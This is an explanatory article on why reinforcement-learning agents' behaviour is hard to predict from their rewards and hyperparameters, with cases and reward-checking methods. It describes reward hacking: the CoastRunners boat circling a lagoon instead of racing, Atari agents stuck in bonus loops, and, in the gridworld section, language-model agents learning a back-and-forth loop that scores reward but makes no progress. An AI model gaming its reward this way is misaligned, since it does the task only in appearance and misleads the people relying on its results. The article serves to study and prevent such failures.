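# Why the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents is hard to predict from their rewards and hyperparameters, and what helps to anticipate it

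## How a reward and a set of hyperparameters produce behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and receives a number, called a reward, after each action. Training adjusts the program to increase the total reward. Researchers have used the method to build players of backgammon, Atari games and Go, to control robots, and to train language models. People choose the rule that assigns rewards and a set of technical settings, called hyperparameters, but they don't write instructions for the resulting behaviour. It comes out of training, and they often cannot predict what it will be.

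### Reward, return and the discount factor

The agent is the program that acts and learns. At each step it observes its situation, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a single number calculated by the reward function. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game.

A good action may pay off only much later, so training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

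$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach it sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

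As a rule of thumb, the number of future steps that count is 1/(1−γ), the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. This is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and only 2 for γ = 0.5. The weights shrink gradually, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. The equivalent time in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. In another of Murphy's examples, an agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 looks about two seconds ahead.

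### The training loop

A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data, whereas in supervised learning, the kind of machine learning behind most image classifiers, the training examples exist before training starts. The agent's policy acts for a while, and the program records the situations, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm uses this record to change the policy. The changed policy acts differently and reaches different situations, so the next record differs too. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that the quality of the data therefore depends on what the agent has already learned.

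*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes how training can go wrong when an agent's current estimates determine the data it learns from next. If moving left currently looks best, most of the new data will come from the left side of the screen. If the estimates then favour moving right, most of it will come from the right side. This feedback can trap training in a poor policy or make it unstable. An agent that finds a modest reward early may also stay near it and never find a larger one elsewhere.

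Two families of algorithm recur in the cases below. A deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues used to play seven Atari games from the screen image, learns to estimate returns, and the policy follows from the estimates. For each situation $s$ and action $a$ the network outputs a Q-value, $Q(s,a)$: the return to expect if the agent takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. With a small probability it acts at random instead, so that it keeps trying new things. After each action the program compares $Q(s,a)$ with a target made from the reward $r$ and the best Q-value in the new situation $s'$,

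$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and shifts the network so that $Q(s,a)$ moves closer to $y$. To soften the swings in the data, the program keeps a long memory of past experience (a million frames, in the Atari work) and trains on random samples from it. Behaviour can still change abruptly. Only the ranking of the Q-values decides what the agent does, so a tiny change in two close estimates can swap one action for another.

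Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Here the network outputs a probability for each action. After a stretch of play the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent's usual result from that situation. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Large updates of this kind can wreck a policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, therefore limits them. Write $\rho$ for an action's new probability divided by its old one, and $\hat{A}$ for its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

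$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where ε is a small number such as 0.2. With that value, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 1.2 times as probable as before. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

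### Settings that change the goal and settings that change the search

The ε in PPO is a hyperparameter, a setting that a person chooses before training and that the agent does not learn. Patterson and colleagues note that recent algorithms have dozens of them. One way to sort them is to imagine a perfect search, which always finds the policy that scores highest on whatever training maximises. With such a search, only the hyperparameters that change what training maximises would still affect the behaviour.

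Changing the discount factor, γ, changes an agent's goal even when the rewards stay the same. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) shows this with a fork in a road. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.1 that return is 4.5, so left is the best choice. At γ = 0.5 it is 12.5, so right is best. At γ = 0.9 it is 4.5 again, because the loss now counts almost as much as the gain, and left is best. Anyone can work out these flips on paper for a fork with two branches, but Murphy explains that calculating the best policy exactly becomes intractable for tasks with very many situations. Designers then have to train an agent to see what it does.

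Reward clipping also changes the goal. Atari games score points on very different scales, so Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1 during training. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if all the rewards in a game are larger than 1, clipping makes the agent maximise how often it scores instead of how many points it gets. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, where a ghost is worth far more than a pellet, a DQN-type agent with clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that the agent learned to hunt ghosts once the researchers replaced clipping with a method that rescales the learning targets automatically.

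An entropy bonus rewards the agent for being unpredictable. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and PPO can include it as an extra term in what it maximises, mainly to keep the agent exploring. Other methods count entropy as part of the reward at every step. For these methods, *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that any task can be extended so that the best policy with entropy included earns only as much real reward as the worst policy in the original task. The policy that earns the most real reward is still available in the extended task, but the bonus steers training away from it. Because the extended tasks are built for the proof, the result gives little evidence of how often ordinary tasks have this structure.

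Episode length is part of the goal, though it is easy to overlook. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. An agent that could observe the remaining time learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the end, because it was rewarded for distance and the fall lost it no later reward. When the learning rule instead treated a timeout as an interruption, with more reward to come, the robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, despite training on episodes of only 200. In another variant, with γ = 1, an agent that could not observe the remaining time stayed in place and collected the bonus for staying alive.

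The learning rate, batch size, network size, amount of exploration and random seed mostly change the search. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the network, and the batch size is the number of recorded steps used for each adjustment. Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best. The seed fixes all the chance events in a run. These settings matter because real searches are far from perfect. Policy-gradient methods, for instance, are at best guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and a task can have many of those. Patterson and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds to the network's random starting weights and the particular experience each agent gets. In a simple task with a cliff, a few of their DQN agents learned to jump off it immediately in every episode.

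Several hyperparameters affect both the agent's goal and its search for a good policy. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards so that one learning rate would work for every game, but this also changed the goal. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) found in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* that in some tasks a more random policy smooths the optimisation problem, which connects separate local optima and allows larger learning rates. A discount factor below 1 often helps an agent reach a higher total reward, even when the experimenter measures that total without discounting. A short episode limit changes the goal, and it also changes the data by sending a stuck agent back to the start.

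Exploration, though part of the training method, can also affect which behaviour counts as best. Some algorithms evaluate the policy with its random moves included, so they converge on the policy that is best for an agent that will keep making such moves. Beside a cliff, that may mean walking well away from the edge. A person who changes one of these settings just to make training faster or steadier may therefore also change what the agent is being trained to do.

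### Score, kind of behaviour, and behaviour in new situations

One might want to know at least three things about an agent before training it. The score it will reach is the easiest to predict because it is a single number and training optimizes it directly, although scores can still vary widely between repeated runs.

The kind of behaviour is harder to predict, because many different policies can earn the same score. Murphy gives the example of a line of squares with a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle can walk straight to the goal or step away from it first and come back, and its return is 1 either way. With γ = 0.9, the detour lowers the return. In large games there are far more ways to earn the same score, and the score alone is not enough to tell whether the agent earned it as the designer intended. For example, one agent in a boat-racing game scored well without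 finishing the race.

Behaviour in situations absent from training is even harder to predict, because it was never rewarded or penalised. Two policies can act identically in every situation the agent has encountered and still differ in new ones. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained simulated bodies to move forward from nearly the same starting pose each time, then tested them from poses across the full range of their joints. A two-legged walker's average score fell from 2,459 to 10. The wider range is a harder task, but that explains only part of the drop, since walkers trained on the full range scored 585 on the same test.

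Other bodies did better. The score of a running figure called HalfCheetah fell from 2,808 to 2,118, which was still slightly higher than the score of HalfCheetahs trained on the full range. Reda and colleagues suggest that this body, like the four-legged Ant, tends to settle into a similar stable position after a fall, whatever pose it began in. A designer could not have relied on that trait to predict the result, because the Ant lost about half its score in the same test, while Ants trained on the full range lost less than a tenth.

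Most of the nine cases below are about agents that play games. They begin with the boat race and reward functions that experts wrote by trial and error. They then cover Atari, simulated robots, hide-and-seek, Dota 2, Gran Turismo, and simulations of traffic, epidemics and flying, and end with mazes, language models and attempts to predict large training runs from small ones.

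## The boat race: when the best-scoring behaviour is not the intended one

CoastRunners is a video game in which players race motorboats around a course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that the company trained to play it. Most human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

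The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It learned to turn in a wide circle, timed to knock over each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

The learning algorithm had therefore worked correctly. Staying in the lagoon scored higher than racing under the reward the researchers had set, and a stronger algorithm would probably just have found that behaviour sooner.

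### Loops in Atari games

Agents also get stuck in loops that score poorly. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained two improved versions of DQN on 61 Atari games, with almost no limit on how long a game could last. In *Bank Heist*, bonuses reappear when the player changes level. The agent learned to take the same bonus over and over until time ran out, and never reached a good score. They saw very similar behaviour in *Elevator Action*, *Kangaroo*, *Krull* and *Tutankham*. In each game, the agent quickly found a loop that gave a small reward and repeated it for the rest of training.

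In *Bank Heist*, the agent repeated one bonus in a loop. Someone who studied the scoring rules could have correctly concluded that this is not the best way to play, and so mispredicted what the agent would do. The researchers also clipped the rewards, so the agent trained on values that differed from the game's scores. In *Bowling*, ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. Clipping may have made the loop in *Bank Heist* seem more rewarding than it was, but Toromanoff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the agent getting stuck on an inferior policy.

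Newer projects still run into this problem. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents trained with PPO on *Pokémon Red* often repeat the same actions or open menus endlessly. Their training program includes several mechanisms to counter such loops.

### A boat race on eight squares

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made a copy of the boat race that is small enough to analyse completely. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall. Four squares have arrows pointing clockwise, and the four corner squares between them are plain. The agent gets a reward of 3 for entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction (*AI Safety Gridworlds*) and loses 1 on every step (*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, 2026). A separate measure, which the agent never sees, is clockwise movement minus anticlockwise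 movement.

A boat doing laps alternates between arrow squares and corners, so its rewards run +2, −1, +2, −1. A boat that drives onto one arrow, backs off and drives on again gets the same sequence. The two behaviours therefore have the same return at every discount factor, and the reward gives no basis for predicting which one an agent will learn.

The agents usually learned to go back and forth. Leike and colleagues saw this with both Rainbow (a version of DQN) and A2C (a policy-gradient method). According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, a PPO agent trained on this reward also learns to do so on its own, while PPO agents trained on the hidden measure behave well. One likely reason is that going back and forth requires the right move on only two squares, rather than on all eight as a lap does.

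On the same grid, some language models do laps and others go back and forth. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the grid as text, without explaining the goal or the rewards, in episodes of 50 steps, which allow a maximum reward of 25. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, without further training, did laps and averaged 24 points of reward and 48 on the hidden measure. Two smaller models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, settled on the back-and-forth loop after Çağatan and Zhao trained them on the reward. They got about 22 points of reward and about 0 on the hidden measure. Çağatan and Zhao explain that these models found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had no laps to reinforce.

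### Calculating when a loop pays more

When two behaviours do not tie, the discount factor γ can decide between them. Suppose a game offers a loop that pays 1 point every 10 steps forever, and a finish line that pays 10 points once, after 20 steps, and ends the game. The returns are

$$\text{loop} = \gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \gamma^{30} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}, \qquad \text{finish} = 10\,\gamma^{20}$$

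| γ | Return from looping | Return from finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Loop |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 1.22 | Finish |
| 0.98 | 4.47 | 6.68 | Finish |
| 0.99 | 9.46 | 8.18 | Loop |
| 0.999 | 99.45 | 9.80 | Loop |

The best choice changes twice as γ rises. With $x = \gamma^{10}$, finishing is better when $10x^2 > x/(1-x)$, which simplifies to $10x(1-x) > 1$. This holds for $x$ between about 0.113 and 0.887, or γ between about 0.80 and 0.988. Below that range, the loop is better because rewards fade quickly and its points start at step 10, while the 10 points for finishing come at step 20. Above it, the loop's endless small rewards add up to more than the reward for finishing.

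An agent could also go round the loop a few times and then finish. If each circuit brings it back to where it started, the return is a weighted average of the returns from looping forever and finishing directly, so it never exceeds the higher of the two. With a time limit and no discounting, looping earns more than finishing once an episode is long enough for eleven circuits.

The upper switch, at 0.988, is close to values that researchers use. Leike and colleagues used 0.99 on the boat-race grid. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 on Atari games so that their agents would take account of rewards much further ahead. In the example above, the same change would take the loop from being worth slightly more than finishing to being worth ten times as much.

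### Extra rewards that cancel out

An agent rewarded only at the end of a long course may never get there by chance, so designers often add rewards for steps along the way, which is called reward shaping. According to the AI lab DeepMind (2020), rewarding the agent for hitting targets in CoastRunners changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

An older example is a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

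Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer first gives every situation $s$ a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. Each move from $s$ to a new situation $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem of Ng and colleagues states that any policy that is best with these extra rewards is also best without them, and vice versa. The reason appears when one adds up the extra rewards along any path, discounting each for its delay:

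$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)+\cdots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. If an episode ends, the potential of the last situation also remains, so designers normally set the potential of every ending to zero.

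In Klassen's example, an agent receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. A designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats the round trip forever collects more reward than one that goes to the goal. If the designer instead defines the bonus as a difference in potential, the agent gains 3 for a step forward and loses 3 for a step back, so the round trip gives −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

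Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in the game a designer cares about.

The theorem guarantees that potential-based extras do not change which policy is best under the original reward, even if the designer did not intend that policy. If the original reward is for finishing the race, finishing remains the best policy, but if it is the CoastRunners score, circling the lagoon remains better than finishing.

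The theorem also does not cover what an agent will learn in limited training. With a good potential, learning can be very easy. Klassen points out that if $\Phi(s)$ equals the best return available from $s$, the best return in the shaped task is zero everywhere, so the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. A misleading potential can draw an agent towards a dead end, and the theorem puts no limit on how long it will stay there.

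### Rewards that treat means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that even a small reward for a useful step can be disastrous. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. A reward function often mixes the two. Their example has three situations:

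- A common situation, worth 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step.
- An instrumental goal, worth −1. From here the agent can stay put or move on to the terminal goal.
- A terminal goal, worth a large number M. The agent then returns to the common situation.

If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on needs about 102 steps per cycle and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20 = 5, staying there earns 5 per step under the faulty reward, while completing cycles earns only about 1.03. The best policy under the faulty reward is therefore to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment.

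Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, mixing a situation's own reward with its value as a route to later rewards leads to this result for any fixed degree of mixing, provided M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect the same problem wherever the agent cannot visit the most rewarding situations often but can easily keep returning to a situation that is useful only as a step to later rewards. They leave a general proof to future work. CoastRunners fits the pattern because a boat finishes a race only once but can hit the same targets repeatedly.

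This is consistent with Klassen's point that the best available return makes an ideal potential. A potential rewards the agent for moving into a promising situation and subtracts reward when it moves out. An agent rewarded for being in that situation collects the reward again at every step, so it does best to stay.

The same mistake can occur in a reward learned from people's judgements, because people tend to approve of situations that make later success likely. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player had to use a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ended the game. The agent received learned reward for reaching the top of the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

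### What the calculation requires

On a small enough problem, a designer can find every loophole of this kind before training. The boat-race grid has eight squares and four possible moves on each, which makes 65,536 fixed policies, and a computer can calculate each one's return almost instantly. CoastRunners has far too many situations for that, so a designer can only compare behaviours that somebody has thought of. Many of the pre-training reward checks in the next section have the same limit.

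It would have been easy to compare the lagoon with the course, using the points from one circle, the time it takes, and the points from an ordinary race. But somebody first had to suspect that three reappearing targets in the lagoon might earn more points than the course, and OpenAI's researchers had assumed the opposite. Finding one loophole also does not rule out others. Leike and colleagues similarly note that test environments can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

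Marklund and colleagues raise a similar worry about correcting flawed rewards, using an imagined AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, and then for longer. A therapist program rewarded for these short successes could keep producing them without ever curing the patient, since the reward stops when a cured patient leaves. Its makers would notice and correct this, but the program might then repeat another intermediate step that they had also rewarded.

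## Experts designing rewards by trial and error, and checks made before training

In CoastRunners, OpenAI used the score that came with the game. Many tasks don't come with a score, or have one that arrives too rarely for an agent to learn from. For these tasks, designers write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what it does and change the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners about the last reward function they had designed, and 22 had used trial and error. Seven had seen their agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it.

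### The Hungry-Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward for a small task called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent moves on a grid of 4×4 or 6×6 squares, with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to be fed for as many steps as possible.

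A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers, one for each condition the agent can be in: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The task's own score is [0, 0, 1, 1], and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

The participants came from four US research universities. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdocs, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates who had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a thorough course in it. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, and could train agents and watch them. They tried four rewards on average. Nearly all (97%) added rewards or penalties for intermediate conditions, although the task didn't require any.

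### Judging single steps instead of totals

The grid is so small that a computer can find the best policy for any reward without training an agent, and Booth and colleagues did this for each submitted reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards had a best policy that did the task as well as possible. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. So 53% of the experts submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some layouts.

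The main cause was that people judged how good each condition was and used that judgement as the reward, as 83% of participants did at some point. One of them, P25, thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and assigned −1 to being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and 1 to being neither. This ranking is reasonable for individual moments, but an agent maximises total reward, and the best policy under these values is to stay at the water and drink forever.

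A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the food is 9 steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid, and that an agent that keeps drinking never gets thirsty. A successful trip for food then earns:

- 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 for walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty
- 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 for about ten steps of eating, with thirst returning on the last one
- 9 × (−1) = −9 for walking back, hungry and thirsty
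- 0.3 for the drink at the end

That is 2.65 over 29 steps, or 0.09 per step, while staying at the water earns 0.3 per step. On 61% of trips, the agent also gets thirsty again before it reaches the food. The table gives the average reward per step, including these failed trips, when the agent turns back as soon as it gets thirsty.

| Reward | Staying at the water | Trips to food 3 steps away | Trips to food 9 steps away |
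|---|---|---|---|
| Task's own score: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| P25: [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |

P23's reward works when the food is close and fails when it is far away, as Booth and colleagues also found. A designer who tested it only on an easy layout would miss the failure. P23 was one of the 30% of participants who mentioned that rewards add up, and warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. But P23's submitted reward gave 0.5 for that condition.

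Changing the most suspicious number is not always enough. If P25 had replaced the 0.3 with 0, a successful trip to the distant food would have earned −0.35 in total, still less than the 0 for staying put. The penalty for walking back hungry and thirsty would have cancelled the reward for eating.

### Rewards that work only with some settings

A reward can describe the task correctly and still fail in training. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it does well with the algorithm and hyperparameters used to design it but worse than some other reward across a wider range of them. They retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three algorithms with standard settings. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct for at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did clearly better with at least one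 of the algorithms. P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 fed steps per episode with a variant of DQN, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2.

The 68% depends on a generous definition of "clearly better", which required a difference of four fed steps per 200-step episode with at least one of the three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 46%.

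Their larger experiment did not depend on what the participants chose. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, the method that DQN extends with a neural network, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed one hyperparameter and ranked them again. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 it was 0.07, and between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 it was 0.11. Knowing which rewards worked with one setting was thus almost no help in predicting which would work with another. Some of this may be noise, since each score was an average of only ten runs, but the largest differences held up over 1,000 further runs:

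| Reward | Setting changed | Fed steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 6 → 47 |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 50 → 5 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 49 → 50 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | learning rate from 0.05 to 0.25 | 49 → 27 |

γ affects both the goal and the search, so either effect could explain the first two rows. The learning rate affects only the search. The reward in the last two rows is the task's own score multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05, so it ranks policies exactly as the task does. With this reward, performance held up well at a much lower γ but fell by almost half at the higher learning rate.

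### Tuning the reward and the hyperparameters together

If a reward and a set of hyperparameters work only as a pair, it makes sense to search for both at once. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, 2024) began by mapping how the two interact in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. They varied one hyperparameter and one reward weight at a time, with 100 values of each, and trained PPO ten times for each combination. The best weight for distance to the landing pad changed strongly with the hyperparameters. The best weight for speed changed less, and the weight for tilting hardly mattered.

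They then used a search program to tune the reward weights, the hyperparameters or both. The program tries many combinations in short training runs and gives longer runs to the promising ones. Four of the results are below. The score is the distance walked for Ant and Humanoid, two walking robots, and the dirt removed for Wipe, a robot arm that cleans a table. SAC is an algorithm that adds the policy's entropy to the reward.

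| Task and algorithm | Untuned | Reward tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

On Humanoid, tuning the hyperparameters helped PPO more, while tuning the reward helped SAC more. Dierkes and colleagues saw no pattern that would tell a designer in advance which of the two needs more work. With joint tuning, the designer doesn't need to know, and it used no more computing than tuning only one. But each search used as much computing as 80 to 133 full training runs, and it needs a separate measure of success that the designer trusts. Joint tuning finds a good combination by trying many, but it doesn't make the result of any one combination easier to predict.

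Designers often train on $J + \lambda H$, where $J$ is the task's own reward, $H$ is a heuristic reward written by hand to make learning easier, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The weight $\lambda$ causes particular trouble. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) point out that finding a good $\lambda$ often takes a lot of time and resources, and that with a bad one the agent may exploit $H$ and do worse on the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this in theory, but they found that methods with this theoretical guarantee often do worse in practice than training on $H$ alone.

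Their own method, HEPO, does away with λ. It trains one policy, $\pi_H$, on the heuristic reward alone, and a second policy, π, on

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H)$$

The program gives the task reward more weight when the second policy does worse at the task than the first, and less weight when it does better. HEPO beat ordinary PPO on simulated robot tasks with rewards engineered by experts. With rewards written by non-experts, on which PPO often failed, HEPO could match the performance reached with expert rewards. But the constraint only requires the agent to do as well as one trained on the heuristic, so it offers little protection if the heuristic-trained agent is useless.

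### Comparing a crash with a parked car

A reward can also be checked before anyone trains an agent on it. The simplest check is to take two rollouts (recorded stretches of behaviour, also called trajectories) that everybody would rank the same way, add up the reward for each, and see whether the totals give the same ranking. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this check to published rewards for self-driving cars. It compared an imagined car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, which people would prefer. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely described its task in full, so they wrote to the researchers behind the others for the missing details. They could then estimate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher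 total.

The other two failed a stricter test that includes risk. Suppose that a car completes a trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes. At some value of $p$, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy reward that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It passes the simple test, since a crash scores less than staying parked. But driving and staying parked earn the same on average when the probability of a successful trip is $p$ = 5/6, so an agent that crashes on slightly fewer than one trip in six earns more by driving.

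Knox and colleagues converted this break-even point into kilometres per collision. All nine rewards favoured driving over parking even for a car that crashes more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, by their rough estimate. For the most cautious of the nine, the car could crash 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.)

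One objection to a realistic penalty for crashing is that it would teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small penalty that increases as the agent improves.

These two tests belong to a list of eight. Two others can show a definite fault by checking for shaping rewards that are not guaranteed to be harmless and for loopholes in the behaviour of trained agents. The remaining four check for warning signs: outcomes missing from the reward, outcomes counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task. Of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly used shaping rewards, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. All eight groups that explained how they designed their reward had used trial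 and error.

A reward can fail these tests without producing a reckless driver. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published work, perhaps because designers had already adjusted their rewards whenever an agent behaved badly. The danger comes when someone trains for longer than the designer did while adjusting the reward, or uses a different algorithm. The calculations also left out discounting, which nearly all the publications used in training, so the agents were learning from somewhat different totals than the ones calculated.

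### Scoring a reward against many comparisons

Muslimani and colleagues turned the same idea into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of rollouts, and a program ranks the same pairs by their return under the proposed reward and discount factor. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau:

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the person. In the driving example, a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked under the reward. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. If the two rankings agree on the other five pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about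 0.67.

To test the coefficient, the researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of Hungry-Thirsty rewards, most of them from the study by Booth and colleagues. Without help, the practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. They did so 93% of the time when given the coefficient, and 95% when also given a chart of the rankings. The test conditions favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score and so contained no human mistakes.

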